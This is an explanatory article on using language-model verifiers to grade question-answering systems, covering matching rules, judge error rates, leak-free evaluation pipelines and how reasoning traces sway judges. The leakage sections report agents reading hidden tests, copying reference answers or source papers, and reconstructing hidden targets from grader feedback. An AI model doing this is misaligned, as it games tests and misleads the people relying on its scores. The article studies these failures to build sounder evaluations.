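# Using a language model to verify answers in evaluation: separating generation from grading, computing Hit and Macro-F1, and the reliability of the grader

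## What an answer verifier does and why text matching is not enough

An answer verifier is a language model that decides whether an answer to a question is correct. Researchers use verifiers to test question-answering systems. A dataset supplies the questions, each with one or more gold answers, which the dataset records as correct. A generator, the model or system under test, reads each question and writes an answer. In much of the published work, a short script then grades that answer by comparing its text with the gold answers. A verifier is a second language model that replaces or supplements the script. Papers also call it a grader or a judge.

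### Question answering over knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. *A Survey on Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2021) gives the example (Rowling, birthplace, United Kingdom). A question-answering system receives a question in ordinary English and has to find the answer in the graph, which may take a single triple, a chain of them, or a numerical comparison. Many questions have more than one correct answer, such as the neighbours of a country or the films of an actor, so the field reports two scores, Hit and Macro-F1, which treat partly correct lists of answers differently.

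The two most widely used datasets are WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ). Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016) built WebQSP in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*. It has 4,737 questions, 1,639 of them for testing. Each comes with a query that fetches its answers from Freebase, a large public knowledge graph whose last version dates from August 2015. Talmor and Berant (2018) built CWQ from WebQSP in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*. To make the questions harder, they automatically extended the WebQSP queries, for instance with an extra condition or a superlative, and paid crowd workers to put the results into natural English. CWQ has 34,689 questions, such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?"

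Both datasets are old, and many of their gold answers are wrong, but researchers still use them widely. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, counted around 30 papers between 2023 and 2025 that used one or both. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) also uses CWQ's 3,531 test questions.

A gold answer in these datasets is typically the name that the graph stores for an entity, but a generator that writes prose may use a different name for the same entity.

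### Exact match

Exact match accepts an answer only if its text equals the text of a gold answer. Scripts usually normalise both texts first. *Cognition on Graph* (2026), for example, lowercases them, strips punctuation and articles, and evens out the spacing before it compares words. This lets "The Atlantic Ocean" match "atlantic ocean", but it handles few other differences between answers.

An appendix by Zhang and colleagues collects examples from real benchmarks where text matching is too strict. A WebQSP question about where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from has the gold answer "Mobile", so "Mobile, Alabama", "Mobile, AL" and "the city of Mobile" all fail. In FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, the gold answer for the author of the novel *Possession* is "a. s. byatt", so "Antonia Susan Byatt" and "Dame A. S. Byatt" fail. The gold answer to a question about the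 earth's diameter is "1.2742e+07", a figure in metres with no unit, so "12,742 km" and "about 7,918 miles" also fail.

Normalisation can fail even when two names differ only in the spacing of their initials. If a script deletes punctuation and then drops articles, "A. S. Byatt" becomes "s byatt" because the lone "a" looks like an article. "A.S. Byatt" becomes "as byatt", so the two still do not match.

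To measure how many points are lost this way, Zhang and colleagues ran exact match first and passed only the failures to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which judged whether the answer meant the same as the gold answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 90.39 to 95.72 percent on FreebaseQA, and GPT-4.1's rose from 47.43 to 56.96 percent on KGQAGen-10k, a harder benchmark of their own. Rechecking only the failures can raise a score but never lower it, so these gains include any wrong answers that GPT-4o-mini accepted as well as the correct answers that exact match had missed.

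A dataset can reduce the problem by listing aliases. *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues, 2024) tested eight small open models on 8,920 legal questions. It scored the answers in three ways: whether the answer matched the main name in Wikidata (another public knowledge graph), whether it matched that name or any of its aliases, and whether it contained one of these names. The figures below give precision, the share of attempted questions the model answered correctly, for prompts that included worked examples and allowed the model to decline.

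| Model | Exact match | With aliases | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM (extra training on legal text) | 35.6% | 73.2% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.1% | 11.1% | 63.0% |

Accepting aliases recovers most of the correct answers that exact match misses for SaulLM, but hardly any of Mistral's, because Mistral tends to put a correct name inside a longer answer. Mistral also moves from last place under exact match to third when the rule changes, so even an evaluator who only wanted to rank the models would have got the wrong order with exact match.

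Exact match does not lower every system's score this much. *BYOKG-RAG* (2025) reports 86.6 percent on its ordinary score, Hit@1 (the share of questions for which the first answer is correct), and 86.8 percent from a language-model judge on a version of WebQSP. On a version of CWQ, the figures are 73.6 and 74.2 percent. The system can take its answers directly from the graph, so they probably already use the graph's names. How much exact match lowers a score seems to depend mostly on how freely the generator words its answers.

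### Containment

Accepting any response that contains a gold answer helps with long responses, but it also accepts responses that mention the gold answer while asserting something else. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which this rule accepts when the gold answer is Edward Hopper. El Hamdani and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which the question asks for the jurisdiction of Rummel v. Estelle and the gold answer is "United States". The response places the case under "the state of Louisiana, United States", which is false but contains the gold answer word for word. They ended up inspecting such cases by hand and writing extra rules for them.

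A plain substring search is even worse, because it finds "Oman" inside "Romania". *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) therefore requires the gold answer to appear as a complete word or phrase, and treats its older substring score as too permissive to support the main claims. Whole-word matching still doesn't fix the Rockwell and Hopper case, and a generator can still get credit by listing every plausible candidate when one of them happens to be right.

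In practice, a containment rule may rarely accept wrong answers. Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, collected 7,500 answers to general-knowledge questions and compared several graders with the majority verdict of human annotators. Their containment rule, which they label exact match, produced only 11 false positives. Its main weakness was rejecting correct answers that were worded differently, as any string rule will when the gold answer is "nuclear weapon" and the response is "atomic bomb". They measured agreement with the humans by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On three of their four main datasets, containment scored between 0.37 and 0.61, and single language-model judges scored between 0.73 and 0.97. On the fourth, TriviaQA, scores were lower, and the weakest judge barely beat containment. Badshah and Sajjad attribute this partly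 to the data, because one verdict dominates in TriviaQA, which lowers kappa.

So the main reason to use a verifier instead of containment, at least when responses are short, is that containment rejects some correct answers. With long responses, the wrong answers it accepts can matter more. Tran had a language model read one generator's long answers in full because a mention of the gold answer showed so little about what the response claimed.

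### The verifier as a function

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write the verifier as a function of three inputs:

$$v = \text{LLM}(q, r, c)$$

Here *q* is the question, *r* the gold answer (the "reference"), *c* the candidate answer from the generator, and *v* the verdict. Exact match and containment use only *r* and *c*, so they cannot detect when the correct verdict depends on *q*. For example, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CompassVerifier* that two mathematically equal formulas normally count as the same answer, except when the task was to simplify the expression.

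The verdict is usually "correct" or "incorrect". Liu and colleagues add "invalid" for responses that break off, repeat themselves or refuse to answer. When a question has several gold answers, *r* becomes a list, and the verifier can judge each item of the response separately. In *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), for example, the judge receives a numbered list of the generator's items and returns true for each one that matches any gold item and false for the rest.

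A verifier can also reject wrong answers that containment accepts. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) uses a judge only after exact match has failed. The judge can accept a response that includes the correct answer as long as nothing in the response conflicts with that answer. Under that instruction, both "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" and Louisiana should fail.

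### With and without the gold answer

Verification is reference-based if the verifier's prompt includes the gold answer and reference-free otherwise. The two tasks are very different, even though their prompts can look similar.

Reference-based verification is mostly a comparison. *CorpusQA* (2026) gives its judge the problem and two answers, and instructs it to decide whether the answers are equivalent and not to attempt the problem. Recognizing that "Dame A. S. Byatt" and "A. S. Byatt" are the same person doesn't require knowing who wrote *Possession*. Comparing answers does require some knowledge, for instance that the initials stand for Antonia Susan or that AUD is the Australian dollar, but usually far less than answering the question does.

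In reference-free verification, the model has no reference answer to compare the response with. *VerifyBench* (2025) includes such a prompt for mathematics, in which the judge sees only a problem and a proposed solution and must analyse them. For a factual question, the verifier needs to know the answer. If it could not have answered the question itself, it has to rely on whether the response sounds plausible, and wrong answers from a good generator tend to. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), citing work by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, notes that judges without a reference tend to be too generous to wrong answers. It adds that judges with only the references are limited by any gaps in them.

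*Return or Revise?* (2026) uses both kinds of prompt, for different purposes. A judge that is given the list of accepted names decides whether an answer is correct. A separate prompt gives a model only the question and a draft answer, and asks for "true" or "false". The paper uses this second result to measure confidence, not to score answers. Using the two prompts this way seems right wherever gold answers exist.

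A model given the gold answer may still grade partly from what it learned in training, though this does little harm as long as the two agree. Lee and colleagues replaced gold answers with wrong ones and instructed judge models to grade against the replacements. On a set of science questions, with random replacements of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, because it often relied on its training instead of the answer in the prompt. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent.

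### Two error rates

Every grader, human, script or model, can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Each mistake has its own rate:

$$\text{false accept rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that the verifier accepts}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

$$\text{false reject rate} = \frac{\text{correct answers that the verifier rejects}}{\text{all correct answers}}$$

The false accept rate is easy to miscalculate because it divides false positives by the number of wrong answers, not by all answers. Badshah and Sajjad found 11 false positives among 7,500 answers, so the false accept rate is higher than 11/7,500. Exact match has a false accept rate close to zero if the gold answers are sound, but its false reject rate is high.

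Describing a grader requires both its false reject rate and its false accept rate, because false rejects lower a score and false accepts raise it. Suppose a generator gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct. A verifier with a false reject rate of 5 percent rejects 35 of the correct answers, and with a false accept rate of 10 percent it accepts 30 of the 300 wrong ones. The resulting score is 69.5 percent, close to the true 70 percent, even though 65 of the verdicts are wrong. Two graders can likewise reach the same total while disagreeing about individual questions, so the close agreement between Hit@1 and a judge in *BYOKG-RAG* is weaker evidence than it first seems.

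A verifier is not necessarily better than a script. Tran set a standard for a language-model judge in advance, the judge did not meet it, and whole-word containment remained the main score.

### Three toy questions

Three small cases show the difference between exact match and a good reference-based verifier.

| Question | Gold answers | Response | Exact match accepts | A good verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
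| 1. Which countries border Switzerland? | Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Liechtenstein | Deutschland, France, Italy, Spain | France, Italy | Deutschland, France, Italy |
| 2. Where is JaMarcus Russell from? | Mobile | Mobile, Alabama | nothing | Mobile, Alabama |
| 3. Who wrote *Possession*? | A. S. Byatt | Iris Murdoch | nothing | nothing |

In question 1, a verifier should treat "Deutschland" as Germany because it is the country's German name, and the prompt in *KnowledgeBerg* explicitly allows translations. Both graders reject Spain because it does not border Switzerland. Neither grader returns a verdict on Austria and Liechtenstein, which are missing from the response, because graders judge only the answers that the generator gave.

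The response to question 2 is a single answer, but a script that splits responses at commas, as it must for question 1, would split it into "Mobile" and "Alabama", then accept one and reject the other.

The gold answer matters most in Question 3. Iris Murdoch was also a celebrated British novelist of the same period, and a reference-free verifier with unreliable information about the Booker Prize could well accept her.

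## Keeping the gold answers away from the generator

A verifier needs the gold answer to reject a plausible wrong answer such as Iris Murdoch, but the gold answer must never be in the generator's context. If one prompt asks a model both to answer and to verify, the gold answer is already in the model's context when it starts to answer.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model, in a single prompt, to name the countries that border Switzerland and then to check its list against the gold answer of Germany, France, Italy, Austria and Liechtenstein. The model can copy the gold answer or use it to correct its own list. For example, a model that would have written "France, Italy, Spain" can drop Spain and add Austria, and its explanation may look like ordinary recall. Either way, the score mostly measures the model's ability to read the answer in the prompt. Telling the model to ignore the gold answer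 is weak protection, because nobody can tell from the output whether it did.

Generating and grading in separate calls keeps the gold answers away from the generator, even when both calls go to the same model. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless the surrounding software passes it along, which the software often does.

### How gold answers reach the generator

The simplest way to leak gold answers by accident is to keep using the same conversation after grading. Suppose a script asks a question, stores the response, then reveals the gold answer in the next turn and asks for a verdict. The first response is unaffected, but if the script asks the next question in the same conversation, the history already contains a question with its gold answer. This matters because two questions about the same film director, for example, may share most of their answers. Saving the last turn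 instead of the first is worse, because the model may have revised its answer after seeing the gold one.

Agents (models that use tools over many steps) can also leak answers through memory and files. If a verifier writes its verdicts into the working folder, the next generator run can read them. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 agent runs and found cases of this general kind, including a software-repair task where the agent could read the hidden tests.

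Gold answers can also reach the generator through the corpus it searches. Datasets often store the question, evidence and answer in one file. If a developer indexes the whole file, the answers enter the search index, and the retriever will find them easily because a record containing the exact question closely matches the query.

A generator with web access can find the gold answers in a public copy of the dataset. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training and testing search agents, blocks dataset pages on Hugging Face, GitHub repositories and any address that contains a benchmark's name. Its examples of leaks include agents that found the reference answers directly and agents that found earlier agents' solutions. It also reports a leakage rate, the share of runs in which the agent tried to reach such material. This rate counts attempts, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean an inflated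 score if the blocks work.

Blocking copies of the dataset is not always enough. Shao and colleagues examined 494 passing runs on Frontier Science, a benchmark whose tasks draw on published papers, and flagged 67 percent of them, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and transcribed its solution. Runs that closely matched the paper scored 0.850 on average, and the others scored 0.403. Looking up a paper is good research practice, so whether this counts as leakage depends on the skill the evaluator wants to measure, which here was independent derivation.

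Few-shot examples, the worked question-and-answer pairs that many prompts include, leak answers if they come from the test set. The maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard for agents that handle airline customer service, found test examples in a demonstration file in one agent's code. On December 8, 2025, they announced that they had removed all of that agent's results.

The question itself can give away the answer, particularly when a language model writes it. *GroundEval* (2026) uses a language model to write its test questions. It gives the model details such as the actor, date and event type, but never the correct label, and it rejects any question that contains a ground-truth string.

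### Retries and verdicts

Verdicts leak information even if no gold text reaches the generator. Suppose a generator has a 40 percent chance of answering any question correctly, its attempts are independent, and a script retries until the verifier says yes or three attempts have failed. With a perfect verifier, a question counts as wrong only if all three attempts are wrong, so the expected score is

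$$1 - 0.6^3 = 1 - 0.216 = 78.4\%$$

The score has nearly doubled, but the generator is no better at answering questions.

The 78.4 percent is the chance that at least one of three attempts is correct, which researchers call pass@3. A developer can use it to see how much a perfect method of choosing among three attempts could gain. It also describes real use when the user has a reliable checker, as a programmer with a good set of tests does. Someone who asks where JaMarcus Russell is from has no gold answer to check against, so the relevant figure for that person is 40 percent. An evaluator can reasonably publish both numbers if the higher one is labeled as using three attempts and gold answers.

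Real gains from retries are usually smaller, because a generator tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions. If it answers half the questions correctly 80 percent of the time and never answers the other half correctly, its average is still 40 percent, but three attempts raise the score only to 49.6 percent.

Verifier errors make the reported score less trustworthy with each retry. The verifier in the earlier example rejects 5 percent of correct answers and accepts 10 percent of wrong ones. Of all single attempts, 38 percent produce a correct answer that the verifier accepts, and 6 percent produce a wrong answer that it accepts. With up to three independent attempts, the script reports a score of 82.4 percent, of which 11.2 points come from wrong answers.

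Using the gold answer to choose among samples has the same effect. If a script generates three answers per question and keeps whichever one matches, the expected score is again 78.4 percent, even though the generator never receives a verdict. This is easy to do by accident, for example by running a system at three settings and reporting the best result for each question. Choosing by majority vote is fine, because a user could do that without the gold answer.

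Verdicts reveal more if the generator can read them and reason about them. A single "incorrect" on a yes-or-no question reveals the answer. If the verifier judges each item in a list of Switzerland's neighbours, the generator can delete Spain and keep the rest, so that every remaining answer is correct even though the verifier never named a missing country. Numerical scores can reveal still more. Shao and colleagues cite a case from the developers of EdgeBench, another agent benchmark, in which agents used feedback to reconstruct hidden targets. The score was 0.835 higher with this shortcut than without it. The largest gap in Shao and colleagues' own audit was 1.00, on a benchmark that gave full credit for an empty submission.

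### How much an answer in the context can matter

An experiment by Li, Miao and Li (2024) in *Simple Is Effective* gives some idea of how strongly a model's score can depend on answer strings in its context. Their system, SubgraphRAG, selects relevant triples from a knowledge graph and passes them to a language model. To test how much the selection mattered, they replaced the selected triples with random ones. In a second version they also removed every random triple that contained a gold answer, and in a third they gave the model no triples. The figures below are for Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, and show Hit, the share of questions for which at least one correct answer appears in the response.

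| Triples in the prompt | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.1% | 35.9% |
| Random, without those containing a gold answer | 33.5% | 22.7% |
| None | 51.9% | 32.3% |

Removing the triples that contained an answer lowered the score on WebQSP by 26.6 points. Random facts were better than no facts only when some of them included the answer.

This comparison is analogous to leakage but does not measure it. The triples are legitimate evidence, and the generator is supposed to find the answer among them. A leaked gold field would mark one name as the correct answer, which nothing in this prompt does, so a real leak could raise scores by much more. However, the 26.6 points probably overstate how much the answer strings themselves helped, because the model did worse with answer-free triples than with none. Perhaps the instruction to answer from the triples made it rely less on what it had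 learned in training.

### The decoupled pipeline, step by step

A decoupled pipeline finishes all generation before any verification starts. Each step below blocks one kind of leak and leaves a record an auditor can check.

1. Strip the gold fields. Split the dataset into a question file for the generator and a gold file that the generator's process has no permission to read. Do this before building any index, so that answers can't enter the corpus. To test it, replace the gold fields in a copy of the dataset with unique random strings, build the index, and search both the index and the logged prompts for those strings. Searching for the real answers is much less useful, because names like "France" belong in the evidence.

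2. Generate the responses. Call the generator a fixed number of times per question, using few-shot examples from the training set only. Retry after a timeout or a lost connection, but never because an answer looks wrong. This prevents retries until success and leaks through examples. The log should hold every full prompt, every file or web address the generator opened, and the reason for each retry. Signs of a breach include a test question among the examples, a file from outside the permitted folders, or extra calls without a technical reason.

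3. Freeze and hash the outputs. Save the raw responses and compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. Keep the hashes where later steps can't overwrite them. This stops anyone from quietly substituting a better answer after seeing the verdicts. A hash that no longer matches reveals an edit, and a generator call with a later timestamp than the first verdict shows that the two stages overlapped.

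4. Extract the answers without the gold. A script or a small model picks the final answers out of longer responses. If it has the gold answer, it can choose the match for the generator: from "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", it may extract Hopper. The extraction log should contain only questions and responses. As a test, delete the gold file and run the step again. It should still work and give the same answers, apart from any randomness in the model.

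5. Verify in fresh, stateless calls. Each call starts with an empty history and contains one question, its gold answers and the extracted answer (whether to add the generator's reasoning is a separate decision). The verdict goes to a file that the generator can't read. This keeps gold answers out of the generator's context and stops one verdict from influencing the next. If the log of requests shows an earlier question or verdict in a prompt, the calls were not stateless.

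6. Aggregate in code. An ordinary script computes the score from the stored verdicts, which avoids counting errors by a language model. Anyone with the verdict file can repeat the calculation. If the published score doesn't come out, or some questions have no verdict, something went wrong after verification.

Shao and colleagues keep similar records for their audits, including the paths and addresses each tool call touched, hashes of the submitted files and the grader's raw output. They count a run as misleading only if the agent's use of exposed material affected what it submitted and the grader gave credit for the result, or if the grader itself credited invalid work. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes a similar distinction on a scale from 0 to 3. A 2 means the agent could reach forbidden content but this was not enough to pass the task,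 and a 3 means it obtained the ground truth and passed as a result.

A language model usually has to read the logs when there are thousands of long ones, and it will miss some cases of copying. On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, the judge used by Shao and colleagues caught 29 of 38 such cases and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine derivations. For a question-answering test, it is probably simpler to treat any access to the gold file as a breach, fix the code and rerun the affected questions.

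### Two documented examples

*Executable Schema Contracts* (Jonnalagedda, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes careful removal of annotation fields. Its system reads raw files, works out their structure and builds a knowledge graph from them. Such a system is especially prone to leaking gold answers to the generator because it discovers every field in a file, including the answer field.

For each dataset, a short configuration file lists what to hide. For TAT-QA, a dataset of questions about financial tables and text, it lists the entire questions section, which contains the answers, their derivations and types, and pointers to the relevant paragraphs. Removing only the "answer" field would still leak useful information, because the pointers could reveal much of what the retriever is supposed to find.

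The filter drops excluded files when the system looks for sources, strips excluded fields from samples before a language model reads them, and deletes anything in the finished schema that still refers to an excluded field. For TAT-QA, the loader also loads only the tables and paragraphs, so it can't reach the questions even if the exclusion list has a gap. Listing the allowed inputs in this way seems generally safer than relying on a list of exclusions.

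Jonnalagedda and colleagues also checked what information the system receives while it answers. At that stage it can add new types to its schema, based on the question or on filtered documents, but it can't add values or candidate answers. The graph may still contain the correct answer, because the tables and paragraphs do. They applied the same exclusions to the competing systems they ran themselves. A leak on only one side of the comparison would have made that side's method look better.

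*OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier that sends feedback to the generator on purpose. An agent writes reusable instructions for a type of task, the verifier writes tests for the results, and the agent revises its instructions when the tests fail. If the verifier had the gold tests, this would have the same problem as the retry loop, so it has to work without them. A verifier can see the gold answers or give feedback to the generator, but it shouldn't do both. Without the gold tests, the verifier is less accurate, and on 84 tasks its pass or fail decision agreed with the real outcome only 60.7 percent of the time.

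The verifier runs in a fresh session, without the agent's conversation, reasoning or code in its prompt. Both sessions share one container, an isolated computing environment with its own files, so that the verifier can inspect what the agent produced. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they isolate the verifier by process and prompt, not by a filesystem sandbox. In a separate audit, they write that the gold tests and solutions stay on the host machine and never enter the container. The two descriptions are not entirely consistent. If the second is right, the gold tests are well protected, and the weaker isolation applies mainly to the agent's own files, which the verifier might be able to open if it didn't follow its instructions.

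They also removed the benchmark's name from web searches, checked the run logs, and found no reference to the gold test files in the agents' actions. The isolation is still incomplete, because the system uses a single pass-or-fail bit from the gold tests when it calls the verifier again to write deeper tests. In the retry loop, a bit like this was enough to raise 40 percent to 78.4 percent. The effect here is probably much smaller, since the settings appear to allow only one such intervention per task.

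### Answers the model learned in training

Decoupling controls what enters the generator's context during the test. It can't remove what the model learned beforehand, which *Glasseek* calls internal leakage.

Li and colleagues report that over half of WebQSP's test questions, or variants of them, appear in CWQ's training set, and that the same problem exists in the other direction, probably because CWQ was built from WebQSP. RoG, an earlier question-answering system, was trained on both training sets together. When Li and colleagues retrained it on each one separately, its Hit fell from 86.7 to 82.2 percent on WebQSP and from 61.9 to 60.6 percent on CWQ. Some of the drop may come from having less training data, so the leak may not account for all of it. The overlap also affects few-shot prompts, because an example from CWQ's training set can be a slightly reworded WebQSP test question, and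 comparing question identifiers won't necessarily catch it.

Models can also learn the evidence behind a benchmark without training on its questions. In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied a search technique in which a language model writes an imagined document about a claim and uses that text to search for real evidence. Across seven models and three fact-checking datasets, the technique on average helped consistently only for claims where the imagined document contained a sentence that the gold evidence supported. This suggests that the models were often repeating what they had learned in training. For FEVER, a dataset based on Wikipedia, ordinary keyword search found 31 percent of the evidence in its top five results. With GPT-4o-mini writing the documents, the figure was 40.5 percent for claims with such a sentence and 23.8 percent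 for the rest. The 31 percent covers all claims, however, and the claims with a supported sentence may have been easier to search for anyway.

Llama 3.1-8B scored 51.9 percent on WebQSP without any triples. Some of that score presumably comes from general knowledge, which a user would be glad to have, but the grader's verdicts don't show whether a correct answer came from general knowledge or from a memorised test question. An evaluator who wants to know how well a system uses its graph should therefore also report the score without the graph, and ideally test on questions written after the model's training ended.

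## What the verifier should see of the generator's work

A decoupled pipeline keeps gold answers away from the generator, but it doesn't determine how much of the generator's work the verifier should read. Besides its answer, a generator may produce a reasoning trace (the chain of thought it writes first) and a stated confidence. The logs also hold its model name and any passages it retrieved. Each of these could help the verifier grade correctly, but could also make a wrong answer look better than it is.

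For factual questions with gold answers, the safest default is to give the verifier only the question, the gold answers and the final answer. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because the most detailed experiments on reasoning traces used judges that had no gold answer.

### Verdicts with and without the reasoning trace

A generator's reasoning trace can contain evidence that its answer lacks. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) give the example of a question asking when Toyota first came to the United States. The gold answer is 1957 and the generator answered 1958, but its trace mentions that some sources might give 1957 for the first import. A judge that reads the trace has a reason to doubt the answer.

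A trace can also hide an error. The same generator answered Amanda Kessel when asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" is, but the gold answer is Lisa Stelly. Its trace describes Kessel as a fan with a connection to the band. This story is coherent, and nothing in it would reveal the mistake to a judge that doesn't know the video.

To see which effect dominates, Tu and colleagues had four generators answer 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (combining several facts), GSM8K (grade-school maths) and MATH500 (competition maths). Up to ten models then judged the answers, once from the question and answer alone and once with the trace added. The judges replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, and an "uncertain" reply counted as a rejection.

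The paper defines its two error measures, overconfidence and conservativeness, as shares of the incorrect and the correct answers. However, the published numbers add up only as shares of all answers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 23.2 percent of the Natural Questions items correctly. When it judged those answers without the traces, its conservativeness was 3.6 and its overconfidence 38.2, and 23.2 − 3.6 + 38.2 gives exactly the published pass rate of 57.8 percent. To get a false accept rate, one therefore has to divide overconfidence by the 76.8 percent of answers that were wrong. For Qwen3-8B as judge, the trace changed this rate as follows:

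$$\frac{38.2}{76.8} = 49.7\% \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{65.8}{76.8} = 85.7\%$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed in the opposite direction. Its false accept rate fell from 28.6 percent (22.0/76.8) to 7.6 percent (5.8/76.8), but its false reject rate rose from 9.5 percent (2.2/23.2) to 44.0 percent (10.2/23.2). The table gives the converted rates for five of the ten judges, all grading the same answers.

| Judge | False accept rate, answer only | False accept rate, with trace | False reject rate, answer only | False reject rate, with trace |
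|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7% | 85.7% | 15.5% | 4.3% |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 19.3% | 57.0% | 25.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 30.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1% | 23.4% | 8.6% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.6% | 7.6% | 9.5% | 44.0% |

Tu and colleagues class the last three judges as strong and conclude that strong judges can sometimes use traces well. The false reject rates make this less encouraging. Claude's agreement with the correctness labels rose from 75.8 to 84.0 percent with the traces, but a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8 percent because so few were correct. If Claude had the same error rates on a generator that was right 70 percent of the time, showing Claude the traces would lower its agreement from about 85 to 67 percent. The error rates may well differ for a better generator, but the apparent gain clearly depends on most answers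 being wrong.

Weak judges seem to improve on GSM8K when they read the traces. Qwen3-8B's agreement with the labels rose from 75.2 to 94.6 percent. But 94 percent of the 500 answers were correct, so a judge could score 94 percent by accepting everything, and Qwen3-8B accepted 99 percent of the answers when it read the traces. It accepted 12 of the 30 wrong answers without the traces and 26 with them. On a MATH500 subset with 70 correct and 70 incorrect answers, Qwen3-8B's agreement fell from 67.9 to 57.9 percent with the traces, and its false accept rate rose from about 53 to 84 percent.

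### Traces from a stronger generator

The strong judges did much worse with traces from DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 46.4 percent of the Natural Questions items correctly. GPT-4o accepted 17.2 percent of DeepSeek's wrong answers without the traces and 87.3 percent with them. Claude's false accept rate rose from 11.6 to 63.1 percent, and the other four judges in this test also became far more lenient. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong, but they did not test this.

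This is a serious problem when comparing two systems. With the traces visible, GPT-4o's verdicts would give Qwen3-8B a score of 41.2 percent and DeepSeek-V3.1 a score of 91.6 percent, a gap of 50.4 points when the real gap is 23.2. Hiding the traces shrinks the gap to 8.8 points, which is also inaccurate. A judge without gold answers is a poor basis for this comparison in both cases, but with the traces it also rewards a system for sounding convincing.

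### Self-judging

A model that answers and then judges itself in one reply always has its own trace in context. Tu and colleagues tested this setup with the three Qwen3 generators on Natural Questions and compared each with a separate copy of the same model acting as judge. The figures are the share of answers each judge accepted.

| Model | Judges itself in the same reply | Separate copy, with trace | Separate copy, answer only |
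|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.4% | 61.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.5% | 70.9% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.5% | 83.9% | 85.1% |

They conclude that the visible trace makes the judge lenient whether or not a separate model does the judging. The results for the two smaller models fit this conclusion well. Those for Qwen3-32B don't, because its separate copy accepted slightly fewer answers with the trace than without it, and the model was strictest when it judged itself. The judges may also have accepted different answers even where their pass rates were similar. Still, the result suggests that verifying in a fresh call won't remove this leniency if the script copies the trace into the new prompt.

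### Irrelevant sentences in the trace

To find out what in a trace affects the verdict, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days, into Qwen3-8B's traces. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8 percent of them were correct.

| Judge | Accepts, original trace | Accepts, statements at the start | Accepts, statements at the end |
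|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

With the statements at the start, GPT-4o accepted only 18.4 percent of the answers. Since 44.8 percent were correct, it must have rejected at least 59 percent of the correct answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected nearly all of them. Replacing one true statement with a false one ("100 days") lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate further, to 13.4 percent, but adding more false statements had no consistent effect.

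The question was whether the answer about pop music was correct, and the inserted paragraph about oceans and bones had no bearing on that. A judge might still reasonably become suspicious of such an odd paragraph. A generator that rambles could lose points in the same way.

Some of these rejections may reflect doubt rather than disagreement, since the judges could only answer "certain" or "uncertain". They also had to reply with the verdict alone, and a judge that could reason first might behave differently. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, produced the correctness labels by comparing the answers with the gold answers, so some labels will be wrong.

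### Better discrimination or a lower threshold?

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges, several of them newer, on questions about images such as charts and medical scans. The judges again had no gold answer. The main test used 84 correct and 96 incorrect answers, with or without a chain-of-thought explanation. On average, adding the explanation raised the false accept rate from 57.6 to 71.4 percent and lowered the false reject rate from 23.3 to 11.7 percent. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so an evaluator tracking only accuracy would have missed the change.

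They used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, *d′*, from its threshold for accepting an answer, *c*. With FA for the false accept rate, FR for the false reject rate and *z* for the standard normal quantile function, the two quantities are

$$d' = z(1-\text{FA}) - z(\text{FR}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(1-\text{FA}) + z(\text{FR})\,]$$

Explanations lowered *c* by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, meaning the judges accepted answers more readily. The explanations did not clearly change *d′*, which measures how well the judges tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

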